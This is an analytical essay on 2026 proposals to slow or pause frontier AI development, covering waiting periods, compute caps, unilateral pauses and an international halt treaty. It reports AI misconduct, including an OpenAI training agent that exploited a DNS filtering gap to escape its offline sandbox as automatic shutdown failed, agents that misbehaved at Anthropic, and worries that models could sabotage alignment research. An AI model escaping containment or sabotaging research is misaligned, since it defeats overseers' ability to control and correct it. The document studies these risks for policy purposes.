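Amodei treats alignment as an experimental science in which researchers watch today's models misbehave, work out why, and train the next ones better. He accepts that nobody can eliminate the risks, but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". He expects a lot from the next year of experiments because models worth studying have only recently appeared. He states the year or two as a belief, and he means time gained before models reach "critical levels of capability", which could mean any of several milestones.

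Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing "with high confidence" how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, warns that models may become able to sabotage research and align their successors to themselves. A developer using such models for alignment research would be relying on systems whose aims it could not check.

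Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is right, researchers need time to develop a science of measuring risk as well as better ways of training models.

MIRI thinks solving alignment depends on discoveries nobody has made, so any estimate in years would be a guess. Its own research programme largely failed, and Yudkowsky and Soares would like to make humans smarter first. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, also gives a condition instead of a date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Researchers could meet that condition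 long before they met MIRI's.

Some of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. The AI Futures Project gave an illustrative example in which full-speed AI development has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and strict American regulation that still kept the US ahead of China might reduce this to about 40 per cent. With figures like these, Amodei could be right that a modest slowdown would greatly reduce the risk, but wrong that the remaining risk would be very small.

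In the same example, regulators would let each company run about a 1 per cent risk of takeover per month, which the group admits is enormously high. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei took in June as his model for regulation, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. The work could still be done within two years, because someone could have a good idea next month, but without a plan nobody can add up how long the steps will take. Amodei's year or two is therefore best understood as a judgement about how useful extra time would be, not an estimate of when the problem will be solved.

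### What a waiting period would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates delays with a computer model of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the model forecasts when AI will reach milestones from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Progress towards these milestones depends on effective compute, which Anthropic's 2023 policy also used to time its tests.

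The forecasters first have to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they used to base this estimate on METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. They now prefer to start from how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up factor, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, one doubling brings them to twice as fast and a second to three times as fast.

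The model also contains a feedback loop. As AI takes over more of the work, progress speeds up, and better AI is available sooner for the next round of research. A waiting period weakens this loop by making companies do their research with slightly older models.

Lifland gives results for two milestones. The first is full automation of AI research, when AI matches the best human researchers, so that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using the AI. The second, which comes later, is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the same model separately to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

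| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days, as Anthropic has adopted, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

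The delay to the later milestones is longer than a single wait because each new model has to wait in turn. But it is shorter than the sum of the waits, because research continues during each one with the previous model, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found.

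A waiting period causes more delay late in the process than early on, because having to use an older model is a bigger handicap when AI does most of the research and improves quickly. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept a rule they expect to cause little delay.

### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

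Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind that estimate slightly understates the delay.

The figure is so small because Anthropic postponed one training run and kept doing research. During the delay, staff and existing models can keep improving the training methods and data, so a run that begins in January should start from better methods than one that began in November. The company mainly loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that help would have made research 6 per cent faster, going without it for 42 days would set progress back by about two and a half days. The forecasters' model is more complicated, but this example shows how a six-week delay can set progress back by only a few days. If Anthropic had stopped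 all its capabilities research for six weeks, it would have lost much closer to six weeks of progress.

The 14-day waiting period would cause more delay than this because it applies to every new frontier model, including those that arrive when AI is doing most of the research. But that depends on Anthropic keeping the waiting period, which it has called an experiment.

The length of the delay also doesn't reflect how Anthropic used the time. If the extra work on alignment and security goes well, it could be worth more than two or three days of delay. Anthropic could have done most of it while training the model, but might then have had less reason to finish the work.

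### How far to trust the estimates

All these numbers are very uncertain, and Lifland's are medians of wide distributions. His estimates for the legal waiting period also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Congress is unlikely to pass anything so strict so soon, and a later or looser law would probably cause less delay.

The model also failed to predict this autumn's acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. The forecasters concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance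 of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent. They looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

They did change their forecasts, and all now expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A year ago, the new version of their model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had. Forecasts that move by years in both directions within twelve months are too imprecise to show whether a rule would gain seven weeks or ten.

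Gould and Bostock used the same model, so their results are not independent support. The ranking of the measures does seem reliable. A postponed training run will delay AI less than a rule that lets research continue with slightly older tools, and that rule will delay it less than one that takes away most of the computing power for research. This ranking follows from how much research each measure allows to continue, so it would hold even if the model were badly wrong about dates.

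The shortfall would also remain if the estimates were off by a good deal. The 60 to 90 day wait would add about a sixth of a year if "critical levels of capability" means full automation of AI research, and 30 to 40 per cent of a year if it means AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not add the year or two he talks about, though they modelled only the waiting period, and he also wants regulators to block models that pass certain thresholds. The difference between two months and five hardly matters to those who think alignment needs many years.

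A longer wait could close the gap with Amodei's figure. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting produced 2.6 days of delay when the wait was 14 days, and 2.1 when it was 60. If that ratio keeps falling, gaining a year would take a wait of at least six months. Westover suggests a six-month wait, and the AI Futures Project suggests perhaps nine months. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially, but his law could reach his target only if the agency made the wait several times as long as he proposes to start with.

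### Capping the computing power for research

A rival proposal from the AI Futures Project would limit how much computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress they expect once AI can do AI research) by a year. But they think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

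The company could keep all its machines running under the cap but use them differently. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for research that does little for capabilities, such as safety work, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The company can sell much more of its existing AI while it develops new AI more slowly, which might make a cap easier for investors to accept than a halt.

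To enforce the cap, the company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help capabilities, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. Sorting is difficult because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count anything with any benefit to capabilities towards the cap. In the web edition of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities research. They concede that the basic method is not robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

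In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a neater way to separate safety research from capabilities research, which was to make companies publish the code and results of anything they call safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then be funding research for its competitors. The drawback is that companies might keep their most advanced methods out of their safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

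A cap slows research immediately, but gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak. A waiting period takes longer to slow research, but gains most of its time when AI is stronger. The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with alignment. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. They also note that Hubinger prefers to stop companies from using new models internally, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

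Amodei's thresholds also depend on risk assessments. Westover compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver can see the edge, the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also expects companies to push hard for approval, and thinks that auditors with no sound way to measure risk would approve dangerous models. Auditors could also err the other way and hold AI back for too long. A cap or a waiting period avoids these disputes because it applies to all models, but its main drawback is that it holds back safe ones too.

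### More safety research without a delay

Delay may not be the best way to help safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company takes computing power for safety from its customers, it still reaches each new capability on the same date. In the model, doing this, with the most safety work early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent at full speed to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

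These results support Amodei's view that what people do with the time matters, and they count against judging a policy only by how many days it delays AI. But a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe would still be intolerable, and Gan assumes that more computing power for safety research produces knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. MIRI doubts this because years of research have left the central problem unsolved. Gan also limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so the comparison does not cover the many-year halt that MIRI wants.

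A company could act on Gan's result without waiting for its rivals or a law, though it would have to serve fewer customers. Lengthening the delay is harder because Chinese developers would catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US could gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Amodei's lower figure just about fits within the time the US could gain alone. Lifland's exceeds it, so he wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while their government tries to negotiate a deal with China.

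## Whether one company should stop on its own

If Anthropic stopped training new models and its rivals carried on, it would probably fall behind within months. In autumn 2026, several writers publicly debated whether a company in that position should stop anyway. Most of them agree that a global pause would be best. The argument began on 31 October, when the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, and it was still going in December.

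Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for a view he thought was becoming a consensus among people worried about AI. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. On this view, a company that takes the alignment problem seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Employees who take the problem seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment or their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects a rival such as China to keep racing. Alexander complains that the view's supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

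Most of the organised campaign for a halt does not call for one company to stop on its own. PauseAI and MIRI both want a pause that binds everyone. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute comes closer to that position, since he wants Anthropic to stop before any law makes its competitors do so.

### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander divides the ways humanity might get through the arrival of superintelligence into two groups. Plan A is any plan that works towards a global pause. Plan C is everything else, including all the futures in which nobody arranges a pause and companies keep racing.

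Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes Plan C but describes it clearly in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his account, careful companies first race to get as far ahead of careless ones as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause together, or, if there is only one, it pauses alone. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it just before the careless companies catch up.

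In this plan, a company's lead over its rivals is the time it has for safety work. A company that is six months ahead when it reaches the dangerous point can spend almost six months on safety before a careless rival gets there. If the careful company stops now, it may have no lead left when safety work is most needed.

Alexander thinks Plan A is better than Plan C but probably won't happen, so Plan C succeeds in a large share of the futures that go well. He therefore thinks people should campaign for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. Plan A needs public awareness, well-informed politicians and verification technology. Plan C needs AI companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment, but those are the people most likely to listen when told to stop or quit. If they do, less worried people will finish the race. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that urging them to stop or quit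 ruins Plan C for a better chance at Plan A, and hurts Plan A too.

He allows that stopping alone could make sense to someone with different beliefs. They might think alignment is almost hopeless, at least during a race, or that racing to build superintelligence is evil whatever the consequences. They might also think racing uses up valuable time, or that people who quit help bring about a pause.

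Anthropic's strategy looks a lot like Plan C. CA23 describes it as racing to build the most capable AI that the company thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 says Anthropic would then finish the self-improvement process and gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive step that makes the world safe from dangerous AI. Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead, which fits that description.

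But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Several careful companies could gain more time by pausing together, because they would probably be further ahead of the careless companies than any one of them is ahead of the next. Alexander prefers a pause among the most careful companies to having one of them go on alone, but such a pause would be difficult to start.

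### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose to argue against a weak version of stopping and admitted this late in his post. On 3 November, Irving (2026) set out a stronger version, a conditional pause, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

A unilateral pause begins when a frontier company says that it has stopped its capabilities research. The company might stop only its frontier training runs, or also stop small-scale research meant to make models more capable.

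A company that pauses on its own can choose its own definition of capabilities research. It can base the definition on its existing teams and projects, which disrupts its other work less. Governments or rival companies would have to negotiate a definition that suited all of them, and Larsen and Dean's work on computing caps shows how hard it is to separate capabilities research from other research. The company also says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time, so that a private pause can grow into a shared one. The obvious danger is that the company will define capabilities research as whatever work it minds stopping least.

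The company keeps its staff and moves them from capabilities research to alignment and products. This addresses one of Alexander's main worries, because the people who care most about safety stay and have more time for safety work. Those working on products can also keep revenue coming in.

If the conditional pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training. This is the plan for a continuing race that Alexander said was missing. It also means that a rival that keeps going will soon face the company again, whereas a permanent stop would rid the rival of a competitor.

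Irving also objects to Alexander's game theory, arguing that a company won't necessarily accept a pause with conditions more readily than one without, even though the conditions give it a way out. An unconditional pause only requires the company to stop, while a conditional one requires it to promise to act on its reading of what its rivals are doing and why. Companies don't tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

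Suppose that a month after Anthropic paused, Google postponed a large training run but kept its researchers working on better training methods. Anthropic would have to decide whether Google had followed its example. Its safety researchers might reasonably say that Google had made a start, and its sales staff might just as reasonably point out that Google was about to overtake Anthropic.

The objection also applies to Irving's own proposal, since somebody has to decide when to resume, but it is weaker there. A company that stops first and misreads its rivals will restart too early or too late, though it will at least have stopped. When every company promises to pause once the others do, ambiguity can keep any of them from pausing. Anthropic's June statement about stopping if its rivals did was close to such a promise.

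A company could reduce the ambiguity by specifying in advance which rivals must stop, what kinds of training they must stop and by what date. It could also ask embedded evaluators to confirm that they have stopped. This would make it harder for the company to find an excuse to resume and for rivals to get away with a token gesture.

Lifland wants something similar for the United States as a whole. He favours an early American pause, partly to show China that the US is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. The US can wait longer for an answer than Anthropic can, because its lead over China is much larger than Anthropic's lead over its American rivals.

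### Whether careful people may race

In his reply to Alexander on 2 November, Mowshowitz made the moral argument that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He accepted that there may be a good enough reason to continue, but said the builder has to provide it.

A deontological rule forbids certain acts even when breaking it would have better results. Most people think, for example, that a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist, but that building something that might kill everyone does seem "deontologically evil". If he is right, a careful company can't justify building it just by showing that a careless one would otherwise build it first.

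That is hard on a company whose absence really would make things worse, and Mowshowitz doesn't rest his whole case on it. He agrees with Alexander that Plan A probably won't happen and that much of humanity's chance lies in Plan C, which he considers Alexander's best point, though he is very unsure how likely alignment is to work under those conditions. He disagrees about what stopping would do. He accepts that it would damage Plan C if everyone at the careful companies stopped, but thinks it might not if a few more people or projects did. He isn't sure whether reasonable forms of stopping would help or hurt, but he expects them on balance to help even Plan C, because advancing capabilities uses up time and people who quit and raise the alarm are effective. Jacob Coxon's resignation is some evidence that such people are effective, since it led politicians to talk about extinction within two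 days.

Buterin replied on 28 November. He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he argues from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. One of them distinguishes weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence, from weapons that work better for people who are in the right. Logical argument, done properly, is of the second kind, because it is easier to argue for something true. Alexander used to say that people should stick to the second kind, since otherwise they can win only by luck.

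A company that is wrong about its own goodness or competence can follow Plan C just as successfully as one that is right. Buterin compares the plan to a post by an American technology entrepreneur who wants the US to dominate AI. He finds the post domineering and jingoistic, and Alexander's essay wise and carefully considered, but he thinks the two plans are basically the same in practice: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we should build it before the bad people do.

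Buterin suggests a test based on the golden rule, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same. Plan C fails this test because if every developer thinks itself the careful one, all of them race, each treats the others as the threat, and nobody gains much of a lead. Something similar happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, since two companies were then racing instead of one.

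Unlike the entrepreneur's plan, Plan C calls for the careful companies to stop at the dangerous point and use their lead for safety. But outsiders can't see that difference until the last moment, when the company is under the most pressure to carry on. After Anthropic's change of policy in February, outsiders have reason to be cautious about such promises.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the relevant part of Alexander's answer on X. Alexander says he is all for bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is for governments and everyone else to agree on a pause, and his second is for the most careful companies to agree on one among themselves. He accepts that these bargains may fail, but he does not think the next step is then to press the better side to surrender.

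He offers four comparisons. He considers American party politics vicious, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender or its arms suppliers to stop. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays on it so that bad people don't dominate it. He admits that none of the comparisons is perfect.

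On 3 December Ben Pace offered some comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and a second group does the same, planning to arrest the cartels afterwards and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest its members too. In another, people invent a social media site so addictive that its users are dying, and a rival group builds a second site that is just as deadly, intending to make it safe once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether he should join the second site or condemn both. His last example is openly about an AI company. A company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than those at the company already building one, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

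Alexander's and Pace's comparisons differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. In Alexander's, the result is tolerable because the Democrats govern, Ukraine survives, and the nuclear weapons stay in their silos. In Pace's, the better side wins by building the thing that does the harm. The comparisons can't settle the argument, because each assumes an answer to whether a careful company could build superintelligence safely at the end of a race. Amodei thinks it could, and Alexander thinks it has enough of a chance to be worth protecting. If MIRI is right that it could not, Pace's last example describes the situation almost literally.

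Pace's story about Mexico also has a government strong enough to defeat both groups. An international halt would play a similar role for AI, but Alexander is asking what to do without one.

Alexander's comparisons are also weak because they involve quitting for good. A candidate who drops out can't usually rejoin the race, and a country that surrenders can't later resume the war. Irving's pause is more like offering a ceasefire for a few weeks to see whether the enemy also stops shooting. Few people would call that a surrender, though it is risky because the enemy might use the time to rearm.

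### An invented example

A small calculation shows how much depends on being able to resume. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that if one careful company stops and its rivals follow, the risk of catastrophe falls by 10 percentage points. If they do not follow, the careful company loses its lead and the risk rises by 2 points. Write *p* for the chance that they follow. Stopping reduces the risk on average when

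10*p* > 2(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above one in six, or about 17 per cent.

Now suppose the company can resume quickly, so a failed attempt adds only half a point to the risk. The condition becomes 10*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one in 21, or about 5 per cent. If the real chance is 10 per cent, stopping for good raises the risk by 0.8 points on average, while a pause the company can quickly reverse lowers it by 0.55 points.

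The calculation assumes that if the company does not stop, nothing else happens. Alexander would reject that, because he wants the company to keep bargaining for a joint pause while it builds. If bargaining alone has a 10 per cent chance of success, stopping first needs a higher chance to be worthwhile.

| Added risk if nobody follows | Chance of being followed that makes stopping worthwhile | The same, if bargaining alone has a 10 per cent chance |
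|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 17 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 0.5 points | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |
| None | Any chance at all | 10 per cent |

Alexander would probably also put the added risk higher than 2 points, since much of the chance he gives humanity under Plan C depends on the careful company's lead. If losing that lead added 10 points, the company would need a 50% chance of being followed before it stopped, leaving bargaining aside. MIRI would choose the bottom row, because it thinks no developer is careful enough for its lead to help. Mowshowitz might think stopping helps even if nobody follows, in which case the added risk is negative and the company should stop whatever its rivals are likely to do. He would not want the decision to depend entirely on this calculation, because he thinks there is something wrong with building the AI at all.

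Irving would object that *p* is not a single number and that rivals can follow to different degrees. One might stop its largest training runs, while another might only delay a release. How quickly the company can resume could also raise or lower the chance that others follow. A rival that expects the company back within a month may wait, or it may join the pause because it sees that continuing would not leave it without competition. If the ability to resume quickly reduced the chance of being followed from 20 per cent to 4 per cent, the reversible pause would do slightly more harm than good, and the riskier one would be the better choice.

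Lifland might accept the method but doubt the 10-point benefit. If only American companies followed, the pause could last about as long as the US lead over China, which he thinks is far too short. Suppose a joint American pause had a benefit of 3 points. The company would then need a 40 per cent chance of being followed if failure lost 2 points, but only about 14 per cent if it lost half a point. His own plan partly avoids this problem by using the American pause to negotiate with China.

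Buterin would ask who chose the numbers. A company that considers itself the careful one will think it a disaster if a rival wins, so it will enter a large number for the added risk, which its shareholders would also prefer. Its rivals, each assuming that they are the careful company, will also conclude that they should carry on. Pace objects that the calculation counts only the difference stopping would make, so a company that carries on building a dangerous machine scores zero and looks neutral. The calculation is still a valid way to compare the options, but it can't be used to judge whether someone who builds a doomsday device deserves blame for it.

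The example shows that someone who thinks Anthropic's rivals are unlikely to follow could still reasonably want the company to try a short pause. To oppose even a short pause, they would have to think that the rivals almost certainly won't follow, that bargaining would work nearly as well, or that the pause would do serious damage.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, which makes it the best real case available. In August it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. OpenAI also kept its largest planned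 run of reinforcement learning on hold.

About two weeks after that announcement, news came out that Anthropic had stopped some of its own training. Mills and Sabin noted that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. The headline of Nolan's Fortune report, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), presents this as one company following another. Anthropic did stop after OpenAI, but it had its own reason, because its own agents had misbehaved. Irving says companies find this sort of evidence hard to act on. OpenAI's example may have made it easier for Anthropic to stop, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

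The second, broader pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training at OpenAI was working on a research question that required searching the web, but it was meant to see only a stored, offline copy. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

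OpenAI had argued beforehand that the training was safe because the model could not reach the live internet and its monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it first stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and to stop running them with tools. Work would resume once the company had confirmed the fix and attacked the system to look for other gaps. It would not resume training the model that got out, and planned to start a new run with better alignment.

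On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An automatic shutdown had failed in September, so this is a real improvement, and OpenAI made it in weeks.

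No rival seems to have stopped training in response. Anthropic put off its next pretraining run in November, two months after OpenAI's move, but probably not because of it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei's stated reason was to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety".

That does not show that rivals would ignore a conditional pause, because OpenAI did not attempt one. It resumed when it had fixed its own system, and none of the conditions it announced depended on what other companies did. Rivals also had only about five days between the announcement and the end of the pause, and a company the size of Google could hardly have decided that quickly to stop its most important work. The pause did show that a leading company can stop training its best models at short notice and start again, which suggests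 that Irving's first step is practical. It could not show what a company loses by waiting for months, since eleven days is too short for much of a lead to disappear.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a company post in which OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changes over time. If its rivals did the same, a company that had paused would have at least one common measure for judging whether they had slowed down, though a rival could still withhold its newest results.

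Companies that want to agree to slow or pause development also have to worry about antitrust law. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman's support for Amodei's call in September to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. This is a practical point in Irving's favour, because Alexander's second choice, a pause agreed among the careful companies, needs a deal between competitors, while a company can stop first without one.

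## Whether an international halt could be agreed and enforced

An agreement between governments would bind every developer at once, so nobody would have to stop first, and antitrust law would not block it. Amodei thinks such a halt is infeasible. He could mean that countries would cheat undetected, that nobody could force a violator to stop, that the agreement would collapse too soon, or that the US and Chinese governments don't want one. The evidence differs for each, and the biggest obstacle at present is that the two governments don't want an agreement.

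### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team set out what it thinks a halt would require in a 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version at a conference in 2026. They call many of the numbers best guesses that would need further study.

Every country that joined the agreement would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from building it. The agreement would limit the computation used to train models, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

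| Computing used to train a model | Rule | Time this would take on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban would start at slightly less compute than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

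These limits only work if inspectors know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a building declared to a new international body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is easier because few companies are involved in producing them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

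Companies would keep their data centres and could still run existing models in them. To check that nobody was training a new one, inspectors would use cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the jobs companies had declared. They might also insist on slow cables between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one.

Limits on computing power would not be enough on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

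The council overseeing the halt would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Each could also use its own spies and satellites to look for violations. If the council approved an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to open it within 24 hours. Members would offer asylum to people who reported violations.

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, even in a country that had never joined. The other members would have agreed in advance not to treat a proportionate attack of this kind as aggression.

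### Finding hidden chips

In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. MIRI's estimates support this for small sites but not for large ones. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. It is unsure about those with 1,000, and thinks those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

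At the speeds the drafters assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the computing limit in about 12 days, and 100 would pass it in about four months. A government could therefore break the rule at a site that inspectors might never find. That would not by itself produce a superintelligence, because the drafters set the limit low to leave a margin. Running 1,000 chips for a whole year would reach only about 30 times the limit, or ten times the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. A government that wanted to build an AI beyond today's frontier would need many more chips, much better methods or much more time.

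It would also have to keep its staff quiet. The drafters rely on defectors to reveal what satellites cannot detect, and they estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers in total. Inspectors could interview many of them and notice if some disappeared from their jobs.

Five Chinese academics at Fudan University's centre for AI governance argue in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that verification would fail because companies could claim to have slowed down while continuing in private data centres. They note that the US Defense Department agreed in May to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, where outsiders can see even less. They also think no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and volunteers who work on AI. MIRI's limit on chips would mostly solve that last problem, since a group with 16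 chips would need two years to reach the banned level. It would do much less about military data centres, because the draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, which a government that wanted to cheat would probably choose.

Existing models pose a newer problem. The drafters say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than to check how an existing one is being used. In August 2025 they thought this hardly mattered, because the models of the time didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a halt that began today would have to stop people from using existing models for banned research as well as from training new ones. Nobody knows how hard that would be, and the drafters warned that delay would make verification harder.

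Chips that reliably report their own activity, even when a government tries to falsify the reports, could eventually help verify a halt. The draft cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or existing chips would have to be switched off. That would be intrusive and expensive, but it requires no new technology.

### Making a large country comply

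The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026), a group of internet policy researchers, raises a more basic objection in its response to Anthropic's June report. It repeats its earlier argument that the United States, China, Russia, India and others would not trust one another enough to stop. It says each would have a strong incentive to cheat, and the others could do nothing about "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power" even if they caught them cheating.

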